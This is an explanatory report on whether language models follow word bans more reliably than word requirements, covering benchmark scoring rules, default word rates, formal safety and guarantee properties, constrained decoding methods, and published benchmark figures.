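# Why language models may avoid banned words more reliably than they include required ones

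## Required words, banned words and how compliance is measured

A large language model is a program that writes text in response to a written request, called a prompt. People often use prompts to require or ban particular words. Several tests have found that models follow "do not use the word X" more reliably than "use the word X" or "use X three times".

The pattern matters in practice because a firm may need its customer-facing model to include a legal phrase in every answer and never name a competitor. The firm wants to know which of these requirements it can safely leave to the prompt. Some readers also take the pattern as a sign that a model can grasp a concept well enough to avoid it without being able to produce the word for it. The findings vary, however, and the gap grows in some conditions and reverses in others, where models include required words but also use banned ones. Some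 of this variation comes from the models and the words, and some comes from the scoring, since a scoring rule can create or reverse a gap even when the model's output stays the same.

A required word must appear at least once in the answer, and a banned word must not appear at all. A required count is an instruction to use a word exactly, at least or at most a stated number of times. A checker is a short program that tests, from the text alone, whether an answer met an instruction. The compliance rate is the share of answers that pass the checker.

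### How a model produces an answer

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A short common word such as "cat" is usually one token, while a rarer word may take several. At each step the model processes the prompt and the answer so far, and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A sampling routine picks one token and adds it to the end of the text. This repeats until the routine picks a special token that marks the end of the answer.

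An instruction about a word is text at the start of this sequence. It can work only by shifting the probabilities at later steps, and in ordinary generation no separate mechanism enforces it. The model also can't change text it has already generated, so a banned word stays in the answer once it appears, and a missing required word can't be added after the answer ends. Many recent models write out reasoning before they answer and can draft and revise there, but they still generate the answer itself token by token.

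### The three instructions in IFEval

The usual definitions come from *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a benchmark (a standard set of test prompts with a scoring method) called IFEval. Because human graders are slow and expensive, and models used as graders make mistakes, IFEval uses only "verifiable instructions", those that a simple, deterministic program can check. A request to mention a keyword at least three times qualifies, but "Write with a funny tone" does not, because people would disagree about whether a response was funny.

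IFEval has 25 types of instruction, most of them about length, layout or punctuation. Three concern whole words:

| Instruction | Wording of the template | An answer passes when |
|---|---|---|
| Required word ("Include Keywords") | "Include keywords {keyword1}, {keyword2} in your response" | every listed word appears |
| Required count ("Keyword Frequency") | "In your response, the word {word} should appear {N} times" | the number of uses satisfies the stated comparison |
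| Banned word ("Forbidden Words") | "Do not include keywords {forbidden words} in the response" | no listed word appears |

Google Research's *instructions test*, a file of test cases for the benchmark's checkers, uses "less than" and "at least" to compare word counts, although the template for counts seems to ask for an exact number. An answer that never uses the word passes any "less than" instruction, so part of the count category works much more like a ban than a requirement. The category also provides little evidence about how models handle requests for exactly three uses.

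Zhou and colleagues made 541 prompts by appending one to three randomly chosen instructions to a base task. They used a language model to remove illogical combinations and rephrase the rest, then checked and edited every prompt by hand. The 25 instruction types average somewhere between about 20 and 65 instructions each, which is few for measuring a difference of a few percentage points. They did not set out to compare bans with requirements. Such a comparison would use the same task and word in two versions of a prompt, one requiring the word and the other forbidding it.

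IFEval is still in use, though. Inspect Evals, the UK government's library of model tests, includes it, as the library's *IFEval* page shows. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) treats it as a key benchmark, alongside the newer IFBench, which has 58 types of constraint.

### One answer, two verdicts

Suppose the prompt is: "Describe a pet shop in three sentences. Include the word *sleep*, use the word *cat* at least three times, and do not use the word *dog*." Suppose the model answers: "A grey cat sleeps in the window of the shop. Two more cats watch the street, and a third cat washes its paws. The owner keeps the dogs in a yard at the back."

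Whether a text complies depends on what counts as a match. A checker can look for whole words or for substrings, meaning the same sequence of letters anywhere, even inside a longer word.

| Instruction | Whole words only | Substrings |
|---|---|---|
| Include *sleep* | fail ("sleeps" does not match) | pass |
| Use *cat* at least three times | fail (two matches) | pass (three matches) |
| Do not use *dog* | pass ("dogs" does not match) | fail |

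With whole-word matching, the model kept the ban but missed both required words, which fits the pattern this report examines. Substring matching reverses all three results. The example is contrived, since all three target words appear in inflected form, but the effect is general. A narrow definition of a match makes bans easier to satisfy and requirements harder, and a broad definition does the reverse.

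Neither definition is always right. Substring matching also counts a word when it appears inside a longer one. Imperial College London's *Advanced Lesson 1*, a programming tutorial, gives the example of a search for "red" that also finds "hundred" and "reddit". The usual fix is to mark word boundaries, and IFEval's checker for banned words respects them. One of Google's test cases bans GENE and TRANSFORM, and a text containing "Generative" and "Transformer" should pass. Another shows that the checker ignores capitalisation, so a ban on POWER catches "power". None of the test cases for required words covers a text in which the word appears only inside a longer one. A checker that matched banned words whole and required words as substrings would be lenient on both. A vendor's checker, documented on DataRobot's *instruction following* page, uses substrings for both, which makes it lenient on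 requirements and harsh on bans.

Inflected forms need their own matching rules because a substring search misses some of them. It finds "cat" in "cats" but not "mouse" in "mice". *MAXIFE* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark covering 23 languages, uses different matching rules for different groups of languages. Its checker accounts for plurals in English, French and Italian, repeated forms in Malay and Indonesian, and suffixes in Bengali and Hindi. Under these rules, "cats" breaks a ban on "cat". Most users would probably agree, since someone who bans a word rarely means to allow its plural. Someone who requires a word may care more about its exact form, for instance when it is a search term or a product name.

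### Strict, loose and partial scores

Formatting can also make a checker reject a correct answer. Zhou and colleagues describe an email that must end with a set phrase. The model writes the phrase correctly but puts it in bold, and the asterisks that mark bold type prevent a match. They therefore report two scores. The strict score tests the answer as it stands. The loose score tests eight versions of it, made by removing the asterisks, the first line, the last line, every combination of these, or nothing, and counts the instruction as met if any version passes. They warn that the loose score counts some real failures as passes, and they use it to complement the strict score.

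This leniency helps with banned words more than with required ones. If a model opens with "Here is a description that avoids the word dog:" on its own line and never uses the word again, the strict score records a broken ban, but the loose score deletes that line and records a pass. Deleting a line can't supply a required word that the model never wrote, so the loose score helps with requirements only in odd cases, such as "Mona *Lisa*", where removing the asterisks restores the required phrase. Two studies may therefore disagree about bans because they used different scores.

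Instruction-level accuracy is the share of individual instructions met, and prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts whose instructions were all met. Across all 25 instruction types, GPT-4 in 2023 met 83.6% of instructions under the strict score but fully satisfied only 76.9% of prompts. For PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, the figures were 55.8% and 43.1%. Prompt-level accuracy cannot show whether models follow bans more reliably than requirements, because it does not record which instruction failed. The pass-or-fail result from DataRobot's checker can also hide this difference. The checker computes the fraction of constraints met and by default passes any answer that meets at least half, so an answer that keeps one ban and omits one required word passes, although the accompanying explanation lists the failure.

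MaXIFE gives partial credit for each instruction. For banned words the scale is:

- 1.0 if no banned word appears
- 0.7 if one appears
- 0.1 if two appear
- 0 if three or more appear

When a word must appear a set number of times, the score is max(0, 1 − 0.1 × D²), where D is the difference between the number of uses requested and the number found. A response that uses "cat" four times when exactly three were requested has D = 1 and a score of 0.9.

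The two scales score failures differently. Under the count formula, an answer that never uses a word required at least once has a D of 1 and scores 0.9, while an answer with one banned word scores 0.7. A model that failed every instruction in these ways would therefore average 0.9 on the required words and 0.7 on the bans. Omission scores lower when the required count is higher, so an answer with no "cat" when the prompt required at least three scores 0.1. Liu and colleagues also report a Strict Score, which turns everything below 1 into 0 and is safer for comparing the two kinds of instruction. Their graded average, called the Loose Score, is unrelated to IFEval's loose score.

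### When the checker is wrong

Checkers of this kind give repeatable results, but they still make errors, and those errors may be mostly of one kind. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the programs that grade answers during model training, found that rule-based checkers for mathematics mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Almost everything they accepted was right (a precision of at least 0.99), but on average they accepted only 86% to 93% of the right answers. Acceptance also depended heavily on settings, with four configurations accepting from 53.8% to 95.2% of the same set of rewritten answers, all of them certified as equivalent.

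Those figures concern mathematics and do not carry over to keywords, but the reason for the errors partly does. If a checker consistently fails to recognise a legitimate variant of a word, it will wrongly reject answers that use the variant when it is required and wrongly accept them when it is banned. It will therefore understate compliance with requirements and overstate compliance with bans, which is the direction of the asymmetry that people report. This does not make the asymmetry an artefact, but a small gap measured by a checker with narrow matching deserves some suspicion.

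The test item, which consists of a prompt and the settings for its checker, can also be at fault. If the two don't match, the checker can work correctly and still give the wrong result. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model compare IFEval's prompts with the code that scores them and flag doubtful cases. Many of the flagged prompts were flawed or ambiguous, and the team corrected them before running its experiments. GPT-5 scored 95.9% on the corrected set. The remaining 4.1% is about 22 of the 541 prompts, so when scores are this high, a few bad items can account for a good part of the apparent model failures.

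Dong and colleagues then wrote nine close variants of each prompt, which rephrased it, added a harmless extra instruction, or changed a detail such as the number of words requested. GPT-5 passed all ten versions in only 78.4% of cases. A compliance rate measured on one phrasing can therefore overstate how reliably a model complies, and a difference of a few points between two instruction types might be partly due to how each was worded.

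One example in *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of conflicting instructions, requires the word "demo" in lowercase, in the second sentence of an email, and in the sense of a product demonstration. A short program can check the word, its case and its position without error, but not its meaning. A model could therefore pass an ordinary keyword check by using a required word where it makes no sense, and it could pass a ban while discussing the banned topic in synonyms. Compliance rates measure only whether strings appear, so any conclusion about concepts needs further evidence.

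The default rate of a word is the share of answers that would contain it if the prompt gave no instruction about it. This rate determines how hard each instruction is to follow. When hardly any answer would contain the word, a model can follow a ban on it with almost no effort, but has to make a real change to its answer to follow a requirement to use it.

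## Why a ban and a requirement are different tasks

Every answer satisfies exactly one of the instructions "use the word dog" and "do not use the word dog", but the two make different demands on a model. They can fail at different points in the answer, they call for different amounts of change to the text the model would have written anyway, and only the requirement forces the model to look ahead.

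### Safety and guarantee properties

Computer scientists who study programs that run side by side have names for this difference. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) divides what must be proved about such programs into safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. A program that never stops with a wrong result satisfies a safety property, and one that eventually stops satisfies a liveness property. Lamport later described safety as what a program is allowed to do and liveness as what it must eventually do.

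A ban on a word is a safety property. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines a safety property as one where any violation happens at an identifiable point in a run, and no continuation can undo it. For a ban, that point is the token that completes the banned word, so a 300-token answer that uses the word even once fails.

An empty answer satisfies a ban. *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (Manna and Pnueli, 1990) describes the same oddity in programming. Suppose the only requirement is that two processes are never in their critical sections together (a critical section is code that only one process may run at a time). A program can meet this requirement by never letting either process enter its critical section.

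A requirement is what Manna and Pnueli call a guarantee property, meaning that a good thing happens at least once. An empty answer fails, but any unfinished answer can still succeed, and once the required word appears, nothing after it can make the answer fail. Manna and Pnueli also show that the complement of a safety property is always a guarantee property, and vice versa. A ban and a requirement on the same word are complements in this sense. "Guarantee" fits better here than "liveness", which Alpern and Schneider reserve for properties that every partial run can still satisfy, because an answer that has ended without the word can no longer meet the requirement.

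Lu, West and colleagues (2020), in *NeuroLogic Decoding*, a method for generating text under word constraints, use the same distinction to keep track of an unfinished text:

| | Before the word appears | After the word appears |
|---|---|---|
| Required word | unsatisfied, reversible | satisfied, irreversible |
| Banned word | satisfied, reversible | unsatisfied, irreversible |

Requirements are easier than bans in that a model has many chances to meet them. A model required to use "sleep" can leave it out of the first sentence and still put it in the second or third, but a model banned from using "dog" fails as soon as it writes the word. Over 300 tokens, the model has to avoid the banned word at every step but needs to write the required word only once. This difference gives no reason to expect models to be better at bans. If they are, it must be because they are very unlikely to write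 the banned word at any given step, and how unlikely depends on the word.

A requirement to use a word "at least three times" is a guarantee property, while "at most three times" is a safety property, which is why the "less than" items in IFEval behave like bans. "Exactly three times" combines both. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and *CS256/Winter 2009 Lecture #5* (Manna, 2009) classifies combinations of a guarantee and a safety property as obligation properties. An answer that must use a word exactly three times can therefore fail by ending with fewer than three uses or by including a fourth, which no later text can correct.

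### How often the word would appear anyway

Suppose a prompt gives no instruction about a word, and the model has the same small probability p of using it at each of the T tokens it writes. The probability that the word never appears in the answer is then (1 − p)^T. In a 300-token answer, a word with p = 0.0001 is absent 97% of the time, and a word with p = 0.005 is absent 22% of the time.

The same formula shows how much an instruction must change p. For 99% compliance over 300 tokens, a ban must lower p to about 0.00003, and a requirement must raise it to about 0.015.

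| p with no instruction | Answers without the word | Answers with the word | Change in p for 99% compliance with a ban | Change in p for 99% compliance with a requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 97% | 3% | 3 times lower | 150 times higher |
| 0.001 | 74% | 26% | 30 times lower | 15 times higher |
| 0.005 | 22% | 78% | 150 times lower | 3 times higher |

The requirement is easier to follow than the ban for the common word in the bottom row. Most dictionary words are unlikely to appear in any given answer, so a test that picks words without regard to the task will mostly pick words like those at the top of the table.

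A model that ignored its instructions would score 97% on bans and 3% on requirements for words like the one in the top row. This gap of 94 percentage points has nothing to do with the model's ability to follow either instruction. For words like the one in the bottom row, the same model would score 22% on bans and 78% on requirements, and would seem much better at requirements.

A word's default rate and its rate of absence sum to one, so a word that makes a ban easier to follow makes a requirement harder to follow by the same amount. It is therefore unfair to compare bans on one set of words with requirements for another. If a test bans "zeppelin" and requires "kettle" in a text about airports, its results depend on the words as much as on the model. A fair test would ban and require the same word in the same task, and would include a third prompt with no instruction about the word to measure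 its default rate.

The default rate also lets us calculate what share of the expected failures an instruction removed. Suppose the model keeps a ban on the rare word in 99% of answers and meets a requirement to include it in 90%. Without either instruction, the word would appear in 3% of answers. The ban therefore cut failures from 3% to 1%, a reduction of about two thirds, while the requirement cut them from 97% to 10%, a reduction of about 90%. The model complies with the ban more often, but the requirement changed what it wrote much more. A firm that wants to know how often its legal phrase will be missing needs the raw compliance rate, while judging what the model is capable of requires the comparison with the default.

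The formula is a simplification because p changes from one token to the next. "Dog" is very unlikely after "a slice of" and very likely after "a guide". The chance that the word never appears is the product of the (1 − p) terms for every step, and a single step with p = 0.9 lowers that chance more than hundreds of steps with p = 0.0001. A ban on a rare word can therefore still fail if the text reaches a point where that word is likely to come next.

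### Why an exact count needs memory

A constant p of 0.015 would satisfy a requirement 99% of the time, but the word would appear between four and five times on average in a 300-token answer. Someone asked to include "sleep" would normally write it once or twice. To write natural text, the model has to raise the probability until the word has appeared and then lower it, so the probability must depend on what the model has already written.

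For exact counts, this matters a great deal more. If p stays constant and small, the number of uses follows approximately a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare independent events:

P(exactly n uses) = λ^n × e^(−λ) ÷ n!

Here λ is the average number of uses, equal to p × T. The chance of exactly n uses is highest when λ = n. Even with this ideal setting, the results are poor:

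| Required count | Best possible rate of success with a constant p |
|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | 37% |
| Exactly 3 | 22% |
| Exactly 5 | 18% |

So a model that had learned how often to use a word on average, but didn't keep track of its uses, would miss "exactly three" in 78% of answers. "At least three" is easier to satisfy because the model can use the word more often than required. A constant p can satisfy that instruction in 99% of answers, but the average answer would then contain more than eight uses.

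The solution is to keep p high until the third use and then drop it to zero. A language model has the information it needs for this, since it processes all the text so far at every step, but it still has to count the uses and act on that count. Chen and Wan (2023), in *Evaluating, Understanding, and Improving Constrained Text Generation for Large Language Models*, propose that models given a list of required words similarly track in their internal activations which constraints the text has already met.

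### Masking and lookahead

The difference between the two tasks is clearest in programs that enforce an instruction from outside the model, by changing its probabilities before the sampling routine picks a token. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, start from Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to do this:

P(next token | text so far, constraint met) = P(next token | text so far) × P(constraint met | text so far, next token) ÷ P(constraint met | text so far)

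The first factor on the right is the model's ordinary probability for the token. The second is a forecast of how likely the finished answer is to meet the constraint if the model picks this token now. The division only makes the probabilities sum to one.

A program can enforce a ban without forecasting the rest of the text. It only has to check whether each possible next token would break the ban right away, and mask any that would. Masking sets a token's probability to zero so that the sampling routine can't pick it. If the banned word is a single token, masking it at every step gives 100% compliance. Yang and Klein call such constraints "prefix-checkable", meaning that a program can guarantee success by never choosing a word that immediately violates the constraint.

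A mask helps much less with a requirement than with a ban. No ordinary token violates "use the word dog", so the only token worth masking is the one that ends the answer. The program can block that token until "dog" has appeared, but this doesn't steer the text towards a place where "dog" would fit. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) shows the result with guidance, a software tool that removes only those tokens that would make the constraint impossible to satisfy. When the sentence had to end with "in the park", both guidance and the paper's own system, Ctrl-G, produced outputs that pass a checker, but guidance's output finished "an heavily secured.in the park", while Ctrl-G, which uses a forecast, wrote "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

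Masking has a drawback for bans too. It lowers the quality of the text, though not the compliance rate. Suppose the model is about to choose between two tokens, A and B, with probability 0.5 each. The banned word follows A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. Without a mask, 5% of texts would begin with A and avoid the word (0.5 × 0.1), and 45% would begin with B and avoid it (0.5 × 0.9). Among the texts that comply, A should therefore come first in 10% of cases. A mask does nothing until the banned word is a candidate for the next token, so A still comes first in 50% of cases. Those texts then have to continue with a token that the model rated unlikely.

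If "dog" is banned, the text may begin "She came in with a guide" and then have to continue some other way. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) give a real example in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*. They asked for a continuation of "The Fed says" with no word longer than five letters. With masking, the model began words such as "mortgage" and "inflation", because the first token of each was short enough, and then got stuck at "mortg" and "infl". Banned words that take several tokens cause the same problem, since a mask that acts only on the last token leaves the beginning of the word in the text.

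For a single word, the forecast is as hard to compute for a ban as for a requirement. The probability that the answer will contain the word and the probability that it won't sum to one, so anyone who could compute one would have the other. Exact calculation is infeasible in both cases because it means adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^94 continuations of only 20 tokens. *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (Zhang, Dang and colleagues, 2023) notes that the problem is intractable for even the simplest constraints on words. A bad forecast does more harm to a requirement than to a ban. With a crude yes-or-no check, a ban is still fully obeyed, though the text is somewhat distorted, while the check gives almost no help in meeting a requirement.

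### Ways to supply the forecast

Researchers have developed several substitutes for the exact forecast and tested many of them on the CommonGen benchmark. In CommonGen, a model receives three to five everyday concepts, such as "dog", "frisbee", "catch" and "throw", and must write one natural sentence that uses them all, in any inflected form.

NeuroLogic is a form of beam search, a procedure that keeps a fixed number of partial texts and extends the most promising ones at each step. It discards any text that has broken a ban, since later words can't undo the violation. It then groups the rest by which required words they already contain, and keeps the best few from each group. Without the groups, the search would favour texts that use the easy words early and then have no good way to fit in the hard ones. The scoring also gives partial credit for an unfinished phrase, so "The boy climbs an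 apple" gets some credit when "apple tree" is required.

Lu, West and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, after training it on CommonGen examples. Its sentences contained an average of 82.2% of the required concepts with ordinary beam search and 97.7% with NeuroLogic, and the scores for text quality rose too. The network was the same in both runs, so at least for this model, most of the omissions came from how the search chose words. GPT-2 could produce good sentences containing those words.

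NeuroLogic tracks which requirements a text has met so far but doesn't predict how the text will continue. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2021), in *NeuroLogic A*esque Decoding*, add this prediction by generating a few tokens ahead for each candidate and checking how probable the missing words become. In their example, "summer" is a more likely next word than "winter", but the sentence still needs "snow", so the search ranks "winter" higher because it makes "snow" more likely to follow. Given "cut", "piece", "use" and "wood", the older method wrote "Piece of wood used for cutting" and the newer one wrote "A man cuts a piece of wood using a circular saw".

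In sequential Monte Carlo, a program writes many partial texts in parallel, gives each a weight, and at intervals drops those with low weights and copies those with high ones. When the program uses a mask, the weight records how much probability remains after masking. Take 1,000 texts in the A and B example, 500 of each. After A, the mask removes 90% of the probability, so those texts get a weight of 0.1, while the texts with B get 0.9. Resampling by weight leaves about 100 texts with A and 900 with B, so A has its correct share of 10%. Lew and colleagues prove that this correction recovers the true conditional distribution in general, although it is only approximate with a limited number of texts.

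The same procedure handles requirements but takes more computation. *Self-Steering Language Models* (Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that forces the word "Glasgow" into a fixed position. After "The year begins", the model gives "Glasgow" a very low probability, so that text gets a very low weight and the program drops it. The method succeeds only if some other text happens to have reached a point where "Glasgow" fits. Requiring a rare word may eliminate nearly all the texts, though nearly all of them would survive a ban on it.

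Ctrl-G calculates a forecast in advance. It represents the constraint as a finite automaton, a small machine that reads the text token by token and moves between a fixed set of states. The automaton for the required phrase "gets cold" has three states: nothing yet, "gets" just seen, and phrase complete. An answer passes if the automaton finishes in the "phrase complete" state. Reversing which states pass turns the requirement into a ban. An exact count also needs very little memory. An automaton for "exactly three uses" of a one-token word needs only five states, for zero, one, two, three and more than three uses.

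To find the probability of finishing in a passing state, Zhang, Kung and colleagues train a hidden Markov model on text from the language model. In this older and much simpler type of model, each token depends only on the current hidden state, and each hidden state depends only on the one before. The program starts at the end of the answer, where the result is known, and works backwards, computing the chance of success at each position for every pair of hidden state and automaton state. Because it sums over these pairs instead of whole texts, the computation grows only in proportion to the length of the answer.

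Zhang, Kung and colleagues report that Ctrl-G, used with a larger version of GPT-2, satisfied the constraints in 100% of cases on CommonGen, compared with 47.0% for FUDGE. FUDGE also uses a trained classifier to predict from an unfinished text whether the finished one will have the desired property, but Yang and Klein acknowledge that it can't guarantee success. The classifier is only approximate, and FUDGE considers only the 200 most probable tokens at each step, so it can't pick a required word that ranks lower.

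Ctrl-G's weak point is that the simple model behind its forecast uses little of the context. Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, found that this model's predictions hardly changed between "they fired the coach after just one" and "they fired the employee after just one", although "season" is a much better continuation for the coach. Their method uses the language model's internal representation of the text to set the starting point of the forecast. It also satisfies every constraint on CommonGen and makes generation only 14% slower.

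All of these programs need access to the model's token probabilities. A user who only writes a prompt relies on the model having learned something equivalent in training. It may, for example, have learned to plan internally towards a word before writing it, so a prompted model may have a forecast even though one is difficult to build from outside.

### What to expect from the evidence

The theory gives several predictions about models that have only a prompt to go by:

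- **Rare and common words.** Models should follow bans more reliably than requirements when the word is rare in the task. The gap should shrink as the default rate rises, and reverse for words that most answers would contain. In a 300-token answer the default rate is 50% when p is about 0.0023.
- **Length.** Longer answers should make bans harder to keep and requirements easier to meet. With p = 0.001, the share of answers that avoid a word by default falls from 74% at 300 tokens to 37% at 1,000.
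- **Counts.** "Exactly" should be harder than "at least", and should get harder as the number rises. "Less than" should look like a ban.
- **Several instructions at once.** Each required word needs a place in the text and has to fit with the others, while another ban on a rare word costs almost nothing. A higher load should therefore add more omissions than violations.
- **Drafting.** A model that revises a draft before it answers can repair both kinds of failure, so drafting should help with everything except bans on rare words, where there is hardly anything left to gain.

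These predictions assume that an instruction moves the word's probability in the intended direction. But a ban has to name the word, and naming it could make the model more likely to use it, an effect called priming. If priming is strong, bans should fail more often than predicted, especially for words that already suit the topic.

None of the predictions assumes that models can grasp a concept but have trouble producing its word. If models did have that trouble, they should omit required words more often than they use banned ones, even when the word, task and scoring are the same and the word appears about half the time without any instruction. For any model that follows instructions imperfectly, the arithmetic predicts a large difference in error rates only on rare words.

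## Benchmark scores for required and banned words

Few researchers publish separate scores for required and banned words, and those who do disagree about which instruction models follow better.

### A claim without figures

In *IndicIFEval*, Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models, from small open ones to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on IFEval prompts translated into 14 Indic languages, including Hindi, Tamil and Sanskrit. They report that models from every family were good at avoiding keywords but struggled to include them, whether once or a set number of times. They take this as a sign that models have "the semantic understanding to suppress concepts" but have difficulty producing the exact word.

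The published keyword scores pool 13 types of instruction, including ones about titles, commas and quotation marks, with no separate figures for required and banned words. They also use IFEval's loose score, which counts some responses containing a banned word as correct but hardly ever one that omits a required word.

Translation could account for part of the gap. The team translated each keyword on its own, inserted it into the English prompt, then translated the rest of the prompt around it. Native speakers corrected 5 to 61 of the 200 keywords, depending on the language, but a correct translation can still be an odd word for the topic. Jayakumar and colleagues acknowledge that required keywords in the translated prompts are often arbitrary and may not occur naturally in the language. Models rarely use arbitrary words unprompted, so banning such words is easier to satisfy than requiring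 them, regardless of how well the model understands the instruction.

The checker may also inflate scores for banned words. IFEval's word-boundary test for banned words uses Python's standard pattern matcher, which doesn't treat the vowel signs of Indic scripts as parts of a word. The Hindi word for water, *pānī*, ends in such a sign, so the matcher doesn't detect a boundary after it and never finds the word. A benchmark that kept this test unchanged would pass any answer to a prompt that banned *pānī*, even one that used it in every sentence. Jayakumar and colleagues describe changing how the code splits text into words and sentences, but this test searches the text without splitting it.

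To get more natural keywords, they also built a second set of prompts from texts originally written in each language. They picked distinctive words, found passages that already met a constraint (such as using a word twice), and had Gemini 2.5 write a prompt that could have led to each passage. This gives a required word a natural place in the answer. Some of the bans are also difficult to satisfy. One Kannada prompt asks for a conversation about a permit to build a house, in which an official must stress that official communication may no longer use the word "building". The answer itself must not contain that word.

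GPT-5 satisfied 75.9% of these prompts on average and Gemini 3 Pro 62.6%, so both failed often enough that a difference between bans and requirements could show. But the averages also cover instructions about the first word and the number of sentences and paragraphs, and the statement about bans and requirements comes from the analysis of the translated prompts.

### Two benchmarks where bans score slightly lower

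*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) introduced ManyIFEval, which attaches up to ten instructions to each of 216 writing tasks taken from IFEval. It also measured how often the May 2024 version of GPT-4o followed each instruction when the prompt contained no others. *M-IFEval* (Dussolle, Cardeña Díaz and colleagues, 2025) extended IFEval to Spanish, French and Japanese and tested eight models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

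| Test | Scoring | Required word | Required count | Banned word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one instruction per prompt, English | IFEval's checkers | 98% | 96% | 95% |
| Mean of eight models, four languages | IFEval's strict score | 89.6% | 85.2% | 84.1% |

In both tests, models followed requirements slightly more often than bans, but the differences are too small to be strong evidence. Even if each of GPT-4o's rates was measured on all 216 tasks, three percentage points is only six or seven answers. The four-language test has 64 required-word instructions and 74 bans, and the average model failed about 7 of the requirements and 12 of the bans. Only four of each are in Spanish. A few answers that opened by announcing the banned word, or a few unusually hard prompts, could produce the whole gap.

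Scores this close to 100% also make it hard to see differences between models and between instructions. GPT-4o failed bans more than twice as often as requirements (5% versus 2%), but most of the prompts were easy for it. A harder set might widen the gap or reverse it.

The benchmarks also require and ban different words. IFEval bans some words that an answer might otherwise use. One prompt asks for the best places to visit in Bohemia and bans "Karlovy" and "Vary", which together name one of the region's best-known towns. A ManyIFEval prompt asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about sleeping well and bans "reason" and "review". Many such posts would use "reason" if it weren't banned. Neither team reports how often the words appear by default, so the scores can't show which instruction changed the models' answers more.

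However, a high default rate doesn't always make a ban fail. GPT-4o obeyed a ban on commas in 100% of cases, more often than it obeyed bans on words. Nearly every English answer of substantial length contains a comma, so a model that ignored this instruction would almost always break it.

Dussolle and colleagues also told eight models to avoid commas, and the models did so 90.2% of the time. But the same models avoided katakana, the script Japanese uses mainly for foreign loanwords, in only 14.3% of cases (8 of 56 answers). They avoided hiragana, the script used for grammatical endings, in 35.7% of cases.

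The difference probably depends on how easily a writer can find a substitute. A full stop or an "and" can replace most commas, but a ban on katakana rules out the ordinary words for many modern things. In a similar French example, GPT-4o was told not to use the character "œ" and asked which hormone declines during the menopause. It answered "l'œstrogène", because the correct answer is usually spelled with that character in French.

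Models also did badly when required to include particular letters. When a Spanish prompt asked them to use the letter "ñ" a set number of times, all eight models failed every time. These results are weak evidence about whole words, because a token often contains several letters and models may therefore have trouble with spelling in general.

### The same keywords, required and banned

*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a fair comparison because its benchmark, MOSAIC, draws required and banned words from the same lists. Each prompt asks for a marketing email, a review, an FAQ entry or an internal memo about one of eight products, and adds between 1 and 20 instructions from a pool of 21. Every product has five keywords, which for a smartphone are "performance", "innovation", "battery life", "camera" and "display". The program that assembles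 the prompts selects some of a product's keywords to require or ban.

In November 2025 the team ran 4,000 prompts on seven models. The prompts contain 10.5 instructions on average, so each of the two keyword instructions appears in about 2,000 of them.

| Model | Avoid given keywords | Use given keywords | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.6% | 94.4% | +5.2 |
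| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 91.1% | 88.3% | +2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 99.2% | +0.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.6% | 97.6% | −7.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.2% | 90.4% | −8.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 89.4% | −8.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8% | 93.7% | −18.9 |

Four of the five open models followed the requirement more often than the ban. Default rates predict this, since the keywords suit the topic. An email promoting a smartphone will probably mention its camera, especially when the product description in the prompt mentions it.

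Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash don't fit this prediction. They almost never broke a ban on these likely words but failed requirements to use them more often, with about 8 failed bans and 111 failed requirements for Claude and about 1 and 17 for Gemini. Neither chance nor the rarity of the words is likely to explain differences this large. Negative phrasing probably isn't the reason either, since *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) reports that models hit an exact answer length 12 to 31 percentage points less often when the prompt phrased the target as something to avoid.

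Claude's result is therefore the best evidence for the claimed asymmetry in these benchmarks, though it comes from one model and 40 keywords.

### How MOSAIC's pass mark affects the comparison

The scoring rule is lenient. For each answer, the checker computes the share of required keywords that appear, or the share of banned keywords that don't. Purpura and colleagues count 0.5 or more as a pass, so an answer can pass even if it leaves out one of two required keywords or uses one of two banned ones.

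The rule is the same for both instructions, but it helps requirements more when the keywords are likely to appear anyway. Suppose a prompt lists four keywords, each of which would appear in 70% of answers by default, independently of the others. A model that ignored the instruction would then get these scores:

| Instruction | Pass mark: all four keywords | Pass mark: at least half |
|---|---|---|
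| Use the keywords | 24% | 92% |
| Avoid the keywords | 1% | 35% |

With default rates like these, a model could score above 90% on "use given keywords" without responding to the instruction. The open models scored between 88% and 98%, but these scores may be weak evidence of how well they follow requirements. Their scores on bans, between 75% and 91%, would be stronger evidence that the instruction changed what they wrote. The 70% figure is an illustration, since Purpura and colleagues don't report default rates for the keywords.

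Even with this leniency, 5.6% of Claude's answers to prompts with required keywords left out more than half of those keywords.

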